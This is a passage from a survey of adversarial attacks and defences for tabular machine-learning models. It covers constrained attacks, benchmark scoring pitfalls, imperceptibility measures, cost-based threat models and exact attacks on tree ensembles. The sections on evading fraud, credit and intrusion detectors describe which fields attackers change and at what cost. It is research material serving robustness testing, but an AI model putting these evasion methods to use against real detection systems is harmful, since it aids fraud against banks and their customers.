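| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

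CAPGD broke 6,597 rows that no other gradient attack in the study broke. Constrained PGD broke 132 rows in total, all of which CAPGD also broke. Testing the LCLD and phishing networks with constrained PGD alone would have made them look robust.

The settings probably explain part of the gap. According to the published formula, constrained PGD starts with a step of 0.1ε, and with the ten iterations used here, the step shrinks tenfold at each iteration. If each gradient has unit length, as is usual with a Euclidean budget, the ten steps together cover at most 11% of the budget. In the 2021 experiments, the attack ran for 1,000 iterations, and about the first 140 steps were the full 0.1ε. It still succeeded on fewer than one LCLD row in ten, so it had other weaknesses besides the short run.

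CAPGD can mislead in the same way. It had no effect on any of the five networks tested on botnet data, yet MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy on that data from 96.1% to zero. Gradient masking could explain this, but CAPGD may instead have failed because the data's rules are hard to satisfy. Constrained PGD fooled the 2021 botnet network on 17.57% of rows, but none of those altered rows obeyed the rules. Whichever explanation is right, a gradient attack alone would have greatly overstated TabNet's robustness.

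MOEVA's results depend on how many generations it runs. With 100 generations, VIME kept 40.8% accuracy on the botnet data and RLN kept 94.0%. With 1,000 generations, accuracy fell to zero for both models, while TabTransformer and STG still resisted the attack.

### Defences in Tabular Bench

*Tabular Bench* applies CAA to more than 200 models. It covers the same five kinds of network on five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and with six ways of generating extra training data. All five tasks have two classes, because Simonetto and colleagues found no public multi-class dataset with suitable rules.

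On LCLD, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and STG's fell from 53.6% to 12.1%.

Robust accuracy in this benchmark can mislead because the benchmark attacks only rows from one class in each dataset: phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware, loans that the borrower failed to repay and patients who died. A model that puts every row in that class therefore has a robust accuracy of 100%. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, apparently one of the best results in the benchmark. But its accuracy on all addresses, phishing and legitimate, fell from 94.6% to 70.0%, which implies that it flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 5.3% to 58.4%, but its overall accuracy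 fell to 10.4% because it predicted death for almost every patient.

The gains for TabTransformer and RLN on LCLD are more convincing because overall accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% for TabTransformer and from 64.1% to 62.8% for RLN.

For data augmentation, Simonetto and colleagues trained five generative models to produce artificial rows. They also adapted Cutmix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, to swap a random half of the columns between two rows of the same class. Adversarial training with the best augmentation for each case beat adversarial training alone in 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Cutmix, the simplest augmentation method, was best in seven combinations.

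Adversarial training and artificial data can work much better together than separately. For the VIME model on the LCLD dataset, robust accuracy was 10.4% with adversarial training alone and 0.7% with only artificial rows from a generator called TVAE. With both, it was 66.1%, and overall accuracy was only slightly lower than with adversarial training alone.

The one-class scoring also affects the benchmark's finding that another generator, CTGAN, gives the best accuracy without an attack. With CTGAN's rows, STG recognised 83.3% of the bad loans in LCLD instead of 66.4%, but its overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 50.3% because it rejected many more good loans.

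All the malware networks resisted CAA, even without a defence, losing at most two percentage points. But in 2021 MOEVA evaded a random forest trained on the same kind of data in 39.3% of cases, so the malware data are not inherently safe. The networks may be harder to fool than the forest. The search may also have been too short, since the headline scores come from 100 generations. Some models trained on the botnet data withstood 100 generations but not 1,000, and the malware data have 32 times as many columns.

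### Does ignoring the rules overstate robustness?

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that tests that ignore domain constraints overstate robustness. When their attack on LCLD ignored the constraints, RLN's robust accuracy was 68.3%, the same as with no attack. When the attack obeyed them, RLN's accuracy was zero. STG ranked last of the five networks under the attack that ignored the constraints and first under the one that obeyed them.

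How robust a model looks depends on how the benchmark counts invalid rows (rows that break the data's rules). When an attack produces an invalid row, the benchmark replaces it with the original and counts the model's answer as correct. An attack that ignores the rules produces mostly invalid rows, so almost all of its attempts count as failures and the model looks robust.

Counting every wrong prediction as a successful attack, even when the altered row is invalid, can understate robustness. Ordinary PGD made the 2021 botnet network misclassify 100% of rows, but every altered row was invalid. The network's robust accuracy is 0% if invalid rows count as successes, and equal to its accuracy without an attack if they do not. Fink and colleagues first counted invalid rows as successes when scoring the standard attack on the CERN network, so ignoring the constraint understated robustness in their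 study.

Whether an invalid row counts as a successful attack depends on the system around the model. The attack fails if software rejects impossible rows, or if the lender calculates the instalment itself, which leaves the attacker no way to submit a false one. If the attacker can submit the whole row and nothing checks it, a wrong prediction on an invalid row is a security failure. A report of robust accuracy on tables should therefore give separate figures for all rows that cause a wrong prediction and for those that also obey the rules, as the 2021 paper did.

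The benchmark provides good evidence for the narrower claim that attacks which ignore the rules seldom find the valid perturbations that exist, though this varies. For an undefended TabTransformer on phishing data, robust accuracy was 82.5% against attacks that ignored the rules and 8.9% against attacks that followed them. After adversarial training, the two figures differed by less than three percentage points for all five kinds of network.

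### Columns that the attacker cannot edit

These attacks assume that the attacker has a lot of access. CAPGD needs the model's parameters, MOEVA needs its output probabilities, and both assume that the attacker knows the rules and can edit many of the input columns directly. In fraud detection, a bank calculates most of those columns from earlier transactions, so an attacker can't edit them directly.

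*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with card payments at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The model used columns such as the number of payments with a card in the past 24 hours. To raise that count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move several other payments into the same 24 hours, which would change the counts for those payments too.

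They therefore altered only what a fraudster controls: the amount, time, location, network details and card. They then updated the calculated columns to match. For example, if a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200 and the attacker lowers the current payment from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. Changing a payment's time makes the update harder because different transactions may then fall within the time window. Exact recalculation was too slow, so they trained models to estimate the new values and discarded columns that these models estimated poorly, which means that attacks that change the time are only approximately valid.

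Melo and colleagues tested a boosted decision tree model on about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The attack budget was a cost that fraud experts helped to set, rather than a distance. Even random search succeeded on 20% to 80% of the attacked payments, depending on the budget. Switching to another stolen card was especially effective.

They then added attacked payments to the training data over several rounds. Their main measure was how much fraud the model catches while raising false alarms on at most 1% of legitimate payments. Without this adversarial training, moderate attacks reduced this measure by about 30%, and the strongest made the model no better than guessing. The training prevented most of the damage but lowered performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. The dataset is private, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment.

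Calculated columns can also serve as a defence. Simonetto and colleagues took pairs of important columns and added a new column for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two values was at or above its average. An attack that moved one value in a pair across its average then had to change the new column too. MOEVA's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% against the LCLD network and from 100% to 0% against the botnet network.

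This defence may have made the search harder without making the model much safer. A bank would calculate the new column itself, so any row an attacker submitted would have the right value. An attack with a repair step could also recalculate the column after every change. Until someone tests the defence against such an attack, the zero on botnet data is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Learning the rules from data

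For most of these experiments, researchers had to write the relations by hand, which takes knowledge of each field and may leave rules out. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them from the training data as denial constraints, a tool from database research. Each constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. It can restrict a single altered row when that row is paired with a training row. To tolerate errors in the data, *CaFA* accepts constraints that up to 1% of the training data violates.

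They judged each set of rules by its completeness, the share of genuine rows that obey all the rules, and its soundness, the share of deliberately spoiled rows that break at least one. They spoiled each row by changing a value so that it broke a rule known to be true. In a table of bank customers, for example, a person the bank had never contacted before cannot have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign.

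On that table, 5,000 extracted rules accepted 88.3% of genuine rows (their completeness) and rejected 75.1% of spoiled ones (their soundness). Using 3.5 million rules rejected every spoiled row but accepted only 14.4% of genuine ones. An older method, which learns true-or-false formulas, accepted 99.1% of genuine rows but rejected only 7.9% of spoiled ones.

The attack has three stages. First, a version of PGD scales its steps to each column's range, rounds values in whole-number columns and keeps categories valid. This PGD attack then runs repeatedly, each time freezing the column that contributes least, so that few columns change. Finally, a solver adjusts the row to satisfy the extracted rules. In 2021, applying a solver after ordinary PGD had produced no successful attack. On neural networks for three datasets, the three-stage attack produced more rows that both fooled the model and obeyed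 the rules than constrained PGD or MOEVA did.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also revisited a claim by Sheatsley and colleagues, who had learned rules with the older method and concluded that such rules make models much harder to attack. The earlier attacks had succeeded on at most 60% of phishing rows under those rules. The new attack succeeded on 87.6%, so the models had seemed robust largely because the earlier attacks were weak, as had also happened with constrained PGD.

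*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) takes the rules as given and treats them more generally, as any set of inequalities between columns. It searches for the smallest change to a row, measured by Euclidean distance, that satisfies the rules and flips a two-class model's prediction. Like the other methods, it can guarantee only that the changed row obeys the listed rules.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether such rows could exist by trying to build web pages that matched them. They collected 11 real phishing pages that their network detected, ran several attacks on the corresponding rows, and then edited each page and its address by hand to match the altered rows. With their best attack, about 55% of the pages evaded the network and still looked the same to a visitor. Enforcing the extracted rules did not help, since the attack did at least as well when it only kept the number of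 changed columns small. The rules included obvious relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. The sample is small, but this is a more direct test than the other experiments, which rely on lists of rules to judge whether a row could exist.

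## How to measure a small change to a table row

A changed row can satisfy every rule of its table and still differ greatly from the original. A loan application with twice the income and twice the loan amount may be valid, but it describes a different borrower. The perturbation budget is supposed to exclude such changes, and researchers who attack tables have mostly kept the norms used for images. Simonetto and colleagues chose a Euclidean budget of 0.5 because the Euclidean norm was the most established option. The changes this budget allows depend on how the developer scaled the numeric columns and turned the categories into numbers.

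### Two scalings that disagree

Min-max scaling divides a column by its range, so that its values run from 0 to 1. Standardisation divides it by its standard deviation. Suppose the incomes in a loan table run from 0 to 1,000,000 dollars because of one very rich applicant, with a standard deviation of 25,000. Ages run from 18 to 78, with a standard deviation of 15. The two scalings then disagree about which of these changes is smaller:

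| Change | Size after min-max scaling | Size after standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Age from 40 to 43 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With min-max scaling and a budget of 0.03, an attack could make only the income change. With standardisation and a budget of 0.3, it could make only the age change. Without the rich applicant's row, the highest income might be 200,000, and the same raise would have a min-max size of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

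Categories cause a different problem. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, so changing the category turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The Euclidean size of the change is always √2, or about 1.41, whether the change is trivial or drastic. With min-max scaling, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attack move one numeric column by half its range, or 25 columns by a tenth of theirs, but never change a category. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would not help, because it would put the third twice as far from the first as the second is, even though the categories have no order.

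### Weighting columns by how closely people check them

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, kept the norm but gave each column a weight:

d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖

Here r is the perturbation, v lists how important each column is to a human expert, and ⊙ multiplies them column by column. If income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, raising income by 0.1 counts as 0.09, while raising the number of pets by 0.5 counts as 0.05. Their attack, LowProFool, uses gradients to push a row towards the desired class while keeping this weighted size low.

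On four credit datasets, LowProFool changed the model's prediction for 86% to 97% of rows. DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest Euclidean path to a different label, succeeded on nearly all rows. LowProFool's perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's but smaller by the weighted measure (0.039 against 0.076 on a set of German loans). This is unsurprising, since only LowProFool minimises that measure. Ballet and colleagues estimated what an expert would consider important from each column's correlation with the label, and no expert looked at the rows.

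Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separated the columns that staff check from those that matter to the model:

n = ‖p · (αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv])‖

In this formula, p is the perturbation, h is 1 for a column that staff check and 0 for any other, and v is the column's importance to the model. The constants α and β set the balance between h and v. If both constants are 1, the formula multiplies a change to a checked column by 1.8 when v is 0.8 and by 1.2 when v is 0.2. For an unchecked column, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The attack therefore tends to change columns that staff don't check but the model relies on.

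Cartella and colleagues tested the formula on the German loans, assuming that staff check 10 of the 20 columns. They adapted three image attacks that need only a model's outputs and ran them on the 82 risky test loans that their model had caught. All three fooled the model on every loan. The Boundary attack changed checked columns 592 times with an ordinary norm, about seven per loan, and 214 times with the new norm, fewer than three per loan. The new norm made less difference to the other two attacks. One went from 554 changes to 465, and the other, ZOO, went from 159 to 133. ZOO changed fewer checked columns without the new norm than the Boundary attack did with it, so the choice of attack mattered more than the norm.

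They also submitted 44 altered frauds to a fraud-detection system in commercial use, which accepted six automatically. No person reviewed those six, so the result shows that the attack can evade the model but not whether staff would have noticed the changes.

### Seven properties

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) argues that distance alone is not enough to judge whether a change is imperceptible, and lists seven properties of such a change.

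| Property | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The new row x′ is close to the original x | Euclidean or max norm of x′ − x |
| Sparsity | Few columns change | Number of changed columns |
| Deviation | The change fits the spread and correlations of the data | √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix |
| Sensitivity | Columns that vary little change little | Sum of the changes, each divided by the column's standard deviation |
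| Immutability | Fixed attributes, such as race, stay the same | Inspection |
| Feasibility | Values stay realistic | Inspection |
| Feature interdependence | Related columns stay consistent | Inspection |

The deviation measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If age and years of work experience usually rise together, raising both gives a smaller distance than raising one and lowering the other. The last three properties overlap with the domain constraints in the previous section.

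He et al. tested FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, on five datasets and three fairly simple models. They counted an attack as successful whenever the label after it was wrong. With two classes, flipping a prediction that was already wrong makes it right, so an attack that flips every prediction has a success rate equal to the model's accuracy. The strongest attacks probably flipped almost every prediction. On census data, for example, FGSM had a success rate of 85.0% against a logistic regression whose accuracy without an attack was 85.3%.

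The attacks changed nearly every numeric column. In a diabetes dataset with eight columns, each attack changed more than seven on average. The mean Euclidean distance between the original and altered rows varied more. Against a neural network on the same data, it was 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.29 for DeepFool, 0.60 for LowProFool and 0.79 for FGSM.

For one patient, for example, the logistic regression correctly predicted no diabetes from the original row but predicted diabetes from all three altered rows.

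| | Glucose | Insulin | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 45 | 29.7 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 137 | 44 | 46.0 | 23 |
| DeepFool | 192 | 13 | 59.9 | 37 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 3 | 67.1 | 42 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack made the smallest changes, yet it moved a patient's record from overweight to severely obese. A doctor would notice that change, and might also agree with the model's new answer.

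DeepFool also changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 census rows when used against the neural network. In a criminal-justice record, it changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group as "Greater than 45". FGSM and PGD never changed race, sex or marital status, but He and colleagues attribute this to the encoding rather than to any safeguard. With a budget of 0.3, the 1 in a one-hot group can fall only to 0.7 and the zeros can rise only to 0.3, so the largest value still marks the original category.

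### TabAttackBench

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, extended the comparison to eleven datasets and four models: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers (TabTransformer and FT-Transformer). They ran five white-box attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), with random noise as a baseline. They measured the first four properties, which a program can compute for any table.

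The three attacks with a max-norm budget (FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD) generally succeeded more often than Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, but their changes were much more conspicuous. On the criminal-justice data, the benchmark classified all of their altered rows as outliers, compared with 6% to 9% for Carlini–Wagner and 22% to 51% for DeepFool, depending on the model. On the census data, the outlier rates were close to 100% for the max-norm attacks, 14% to 34% for Carlini–Wagner and 20% to 46% for DeepFool.

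To compare the attacks overall, the benchmark combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score, where lower is better. It sets two thresholds from the best results with random noise, a success rate of 65.9% and a score of 0.181. Most of DeepFool's results beat both. Carlini–Wagner's results fell into two groups, both hard to notice but only one effective. The three max-norm attacks were effective but easy to notice.

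This ranking depends partly on how the benchmark computes the score. He and colleagues chose a harmonic mean so that a weakness on any one measure would show. But a harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value, and low values are good here, so one very good result can outweigh three bad ones. For example, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.52 but a harmonic mean of 0.04. The published formula for the outlier rate is also flawed. It measures how far a row moved, not how unusual the new row is, so a move from one ordinary row to another could count as an outlier.

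The budgets also affect the trade-off. The paper gives a common budget of 0.3 for the three max-norm attacks, but the reported distances do not fit it. The breast-cancer data have 30 columns, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that budget allows a Euclidean distance of at most 0.3 × √30 = 1.64. PGD's average distance against FT-Transformer was 2.11. The distances probably come from budgets tuned separately for each model, and the tuned budget in this case was 1. On a housing dataset, distances were about 0.9 for two models and 0.3 for the other two. The paper attributes this difference to the models' design, but a simpler explanation is that the tuned budget was 0.3 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

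FGSM uses its whole budget even when a smaller change would work, whereas DeepFool stops soon after the predicted label changes. The benchmark shows that max-norm attacks with large budgets produce conspicuous rows. A fairer comparison would use the smallest budget at which FGSM changes the model's prediction for each row.

Some differences between attacks also depart from the usual pattern on images. On several numeric datasets, FGSM did about as well as the two many-step attacks. Against FT-Transformer, the basic iterative method's success rate even fell as its budget grew, from 100% to about 40% on a particle-physics dataset. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the search was failing to find successful changes that were still available. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

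### Staying close to real data

Another approach changes a compressed description of the row instead of the row itself. The description comes from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a row into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns z back into a row. The possible values of z form the latent space. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps the values of z close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby points in the latent space decode to similar, realistic rows.

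He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, search this space for a small change δ that minimises

λ · max(f_y(x̃) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ fᵢ(x̃) + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

where x̃ is the row decoded from z + δ and fᵢ is the model's score for class i. The first term reaches zero once some wrong class outscores the true class y by at least κ. The second keeps δ small, and λ sets the balance. The decoder always picks one value for each category, and a change of category no longer has a fixed size of √2.

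They also propose a new measure, the in-distribution success rate, which counts adversarial rows that are statistically indistinguishable from the original data. On six datasets and three kinds of model, the method produced far fewer outliers than attacks that change the columns directly, such as FGSM and PGD. The method works well only if the autoencoder has enough training data to reconstruct rows accurately, because the decoder rewrites the entire row. Even with δ = 0, an inaccurate decoder could change someone's age or marital status.

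A realistic row can still be a large change from the original. If the attack turns a poor applicant into an ordinary, richer one, the new row fits the data, but the applicant may now deserve the loan. Limiting δ reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a given distance in latent space doesn't correspond to a fixed change in dollars or years.

### What people have checked

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues noted that nobody had tested the earlier measures, including those of Ballet and colleagues, against human judgement or compared them with one another. They still thought imperceptibility mattered where staff review decisions, citing work with a major bank in which manual checks could stop an attack. *TabAttackBench* also uses only computed measures. The evidence for tables is therefore weaker than for electrocardiograms, where clinicians judged the altered recordings.

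Tables would also need a different kind of test, because a fraud analyst sees only the submitted row and can't compare it with the original. The analyst may miss a large change if the row still looks ordinary, but notice a small one that makes two columns contradict each other. How close the altered row is to the original matters more for whether the correct answer has stayed the same. Loan officers could test that by judging the original and altered applications separately, without knowing which was which.

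### Cost instead of imperceptibility

For many attackers, it does not matter whether a change is noticeable. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or its device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and argue that the question has no clear answer. They replace the norm with the attacker's cost, c(x, x′) ≤ ε, or with a minimum profit:

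g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here g is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds, and τ is the smallest profit they will accept. In conference slides with the same title, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) give the example of a $267 payment. Changing the card type costs the fraudster $20, the email address 50 cents and the billing country $14. The total is $34.50, which leaves a profit of $232.50. The same changes to a $28 payment would lose the fraudster $6.50. In one-hot encoding, both sets of changes have a Euclidean size of √6, or about 2.45. A test that limits this size to 0.5 would exclude both attacks.

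Costs need not be proportional to distance either. A person can raise their credit score by paying someone with an excellent record to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal, at an estimated $10,000, halves the gap between the person's score and the maximum of 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

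They also drop the requirement that the altered row keep its true label. This makes sense for fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud no matter how many columns the thief changes. It makes less sense for the diabetes data, where different measurements may mean a different diagnosis.

One attack repeatedly makes the change that most raises the model's score for the desired class per dollar. In a test on online payments, changing the device cost the attacker 10 cents, the email domain 20 cents and the card type $20. With a budget of $10, the attacker cannot afford to change the card type, so can spend at most 30 cents. The attack still succeeded on 45% of payments, averaged over three kinds of model. With no limit on cost, it succeeded on 68%. The prices are estimates, some based on illegal online markets, and the experiments treat the columns that the attacker can change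 as independent.

The choice between cost and profit also affects defences. Adversarial training against a fixed cost protects a $10 payment and a $1,000 payment equally, although the second is worth much more to a thief. On a dataset of home loans, fixed-cost training did little against an attacker seeking profit, and in one setting it increased the attacker's profit. Training against a profit-seeking attacker gave some protection against both kinds of attacker.

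A simpler defence is to remove every column that the attacker can change. On the payment data, this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. In a test of detecting automated Twitter accounts, it lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training could do almost no better.

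## Tree ensembles, where gradient attacks do not work directly

Most of the attacks described so far need a neural network, but many tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, like the card-fraud detector that Melo and colleagues attacked. A decision tree sends each row through a series of comparisons, such as whether income is below 40,000 dollars, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble combines the numbers from many trees and compares the result with a cut-off. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained separately on random subsets of the rows and columns. Gradient boosting, best known through the XGBoost software, adds trees one at a time, fits each to the remaining errors, and sums their outputs.

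Trees remain standard partly because they handle mixed column types, different scales and missing values with little preparation. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model on up to 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. *TabArena* (2025) reports that boosted trees are still competitive, although neural networks match them when given more computing time and foundation models do best on small datasets.

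### Three trees with one split each

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the outputs of these three trees add up to more than zero.

| Comparison | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $40,000 | −2 | +1 |
| Income below $60,000 | −1 | +2 |
| Debt below $5,000 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

An applicant who earns $39,800 and owes $4,000 scores −2 − 1 + 1.5 = −1.5, so the lender refuses the loan. With $100 more income, the score is still −1.5. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so FGSM leaves the row unchanged. With $200 more income, the first tree's output changes to +1, the score rises to +1.5 and the lender approves the loan. Because of this extreme gradient masking, a tester who ran only FGSM would conclude that the model was perfectly robust.

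The thresholds also make an exact answer possible. They divide income into three intervals and debt into two, which gives six boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. The tester can find the smallest successful change by measuring the distance to each box with a positive score and taking the shortest. This becomes impractical for larger models, because 100 thresholds on each of 28 columns would give about 10⁵⁶ boxes.

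### Exact search and its cost

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to search the boxes without listing them. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the constraints and the objective are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each comparison gets a variable p that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. For the applicant above, the program is:

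minimise 200(1 − p₁) + 20,000(1 − p₂) + 1,000(1 − p₃)

subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ and 1.5 − 3p₁ − 3p₂ + 3p₃ > 0

The first line is the total change in dollars, and the last expression is the ensemble's score. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ is there because an income below $40,000 is also below $60,000. The solution is p₁ = 0 and p₂ = p₃ = 1, for a total change of $200. For deeper trees, the program also has a variable for each leaf, with constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree, consistent with the comparisons.

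When the solver finishes, it has proved that no change smaller than the one it found would alter the prediction. If the tester instead sets a budget ε and the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, no perturbation within that budget can change the prediction. Tests of image classifiers rarely provide such a proof.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried the method on models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They chose images because pixels can vary independently. A boosted ensemble and a random forest had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest of the seven models to fool under all four distances tested. The attacks on two of the other models, including the neural network, were approximate and may have overstated those models' robustness, but the trees were also easier to fool than the other three, for which the search was exact.

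Proving that a tree ensemble is robust can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues showed that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. They proved this by turning a logic puzzle into trees. If the puzzle has 13 conditions, each becomes a tree that outputs +1 when its condition holds and −13 when it fails, so the total is positive only if every condition holds.

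*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that starts from an input the model already misclassifies and notes which leaf the input reaches in each tree. It then changes one tree's leaf at a time, choosing the change that brings the input closest to the original while keeping it misclassified. On a digit classifier with 200 trees per class, the attack took 0.237 seconds per image, while an exact search for the smallest perturbation took 375 seconds. The attack's perturbations were 2.07 times as large as the proven minimum, compared with 4 to 14 times for three attacks that only query the model.

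Finding the exact worst case takes little compute for a single tree or an ensemble of one-split trees. In the lending example, income contributes −3, 0 or +3 to the score and debt contributes +1.5 or −1.5. Because each one-split tree uses only one column, under a max-norm budget a tester can find the worst case for each column separately and add the results. This shortcut doesn't work for ensembles of deeper trees, which combine several columns.

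### Attacks that only query the model

Black-box attacks run on trees without modification, but some estimate a gradient. ZOO, for example, changes each column slightly and measures the resulting change in loss, which would usually be zero on the lending model.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared ZOO with Square Attack, which makes random changes to groups of columns and keeps those that increase the loss. They averaged accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. For XGBoost on phishing data, the average was 0.980 under ZOO, almost equal to the accuracy without an attack, but 0.362 under Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. The random forest's scores were closer together, at 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack. They attribute this to averaging across trees, which makes the forest's output smoother.

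These attacks ignored domain constraints, so the low scores may overstate the danger. A yes-or-no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget allows a change of at most 0.15. A change that small cannot turn a 1 into a 0, but it can cross a threshold that the training software placed just below 1. Some of the successful attacks may therefore depend on values such as 0.9, which no real web address would have.

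### Exact results under domain constraints

A mixed-integer program can include many domain constraints directly. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of one-hot columns, which need only one extra equation.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied exact search to models that detect attacks in summaries of network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 columns, mostly packet sizes and timings, but not the server's responses. Whole-number columns had to stay whole, and each minimum had to stay below the corresponding mean and maximum. Zaro set the limit on changes, ε, on a logarithmic scale. An ε of 0.2 lets a typical column grow to about 1.9 times its value, and an ε of 0.5 lets it grow to about five times.

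At ε = 0.5, the random forest provably detected 98.8–99.3% of the malicious traffic and XGBoost 99.3–99.7%. These are ranges because the solver left 49 cases undecided. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely on columns the attacker cannot change.

The program left out some rules, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. The proofs still hold, because if no perturbation in the larger set succeeds, none that also obeys the missing rules can succeed. But some of the 55 successful perturbations that the solver found may describe impossible traffic.

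*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) got very different results without such limits. It also used traffic from the CIC-IDS2017 collection, but let the attack change every column. At ε = 0.30, the attack's success rate against XGBoost was 38.5 percentage points higher than that of random noise of the same size. The two studies differ in other ways too, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference.

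Zaro's proofs also apply only near attacks the model was trained on. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the random forest detected 76.2% of that family's traffic on average, and XGBoost detected only 40.2%.

### Genetic search and transfer attacks

Trees are not always this safe from attacks that obey the dataset's rules. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA on a random forest and XGBoost. The gradient part of CAA cannot run on trees, which left only its genetic search, MOEVA. They also tried transfer attacks from other models, including two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These are pretrained transformers that predict labels for a new table from a sample of its labelled rows, so an attacker can use one as a stand-in for the target without training anything.

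The table shows robust accuracy (%) for the class the attacker wants to escape. The last column gives the result for whichever neural network was the best source.

| Data and target | No attack | Direct attack | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From the other tree model | From the best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 39.2 | 6.5 |
| LCLD, XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 10.2 |
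| Phishing, random forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 78.8 | 76.3 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 46.6 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| Intensive care, XGBoost | 80.4 | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 60.8 |

Perturbations computed on the foundation models transferred fairly well to trees. In five of the six cases, both foundation models were better sources than the other tree model. But an ordinary neural network was usually better still, and a foundation model was the best source only for XGBoost on the intensive-care data.

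In the first row, the direct attack left the random forest's accuracy at 27.5%, even with access to the forest's own output probabilities, while perturbations computed on the neural network VIME reduced it to 6.5%. The genetic search used in the direct attack therefore missed many valid perturbations. Comparisons between trees and neural networks under CAA may favour the trees, because only half of the attack, the genetic search, works on them. Testing the trees on perturbations computed against a differentiable model is an additional check that takes little extra effort.

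### Training trees for the worst case

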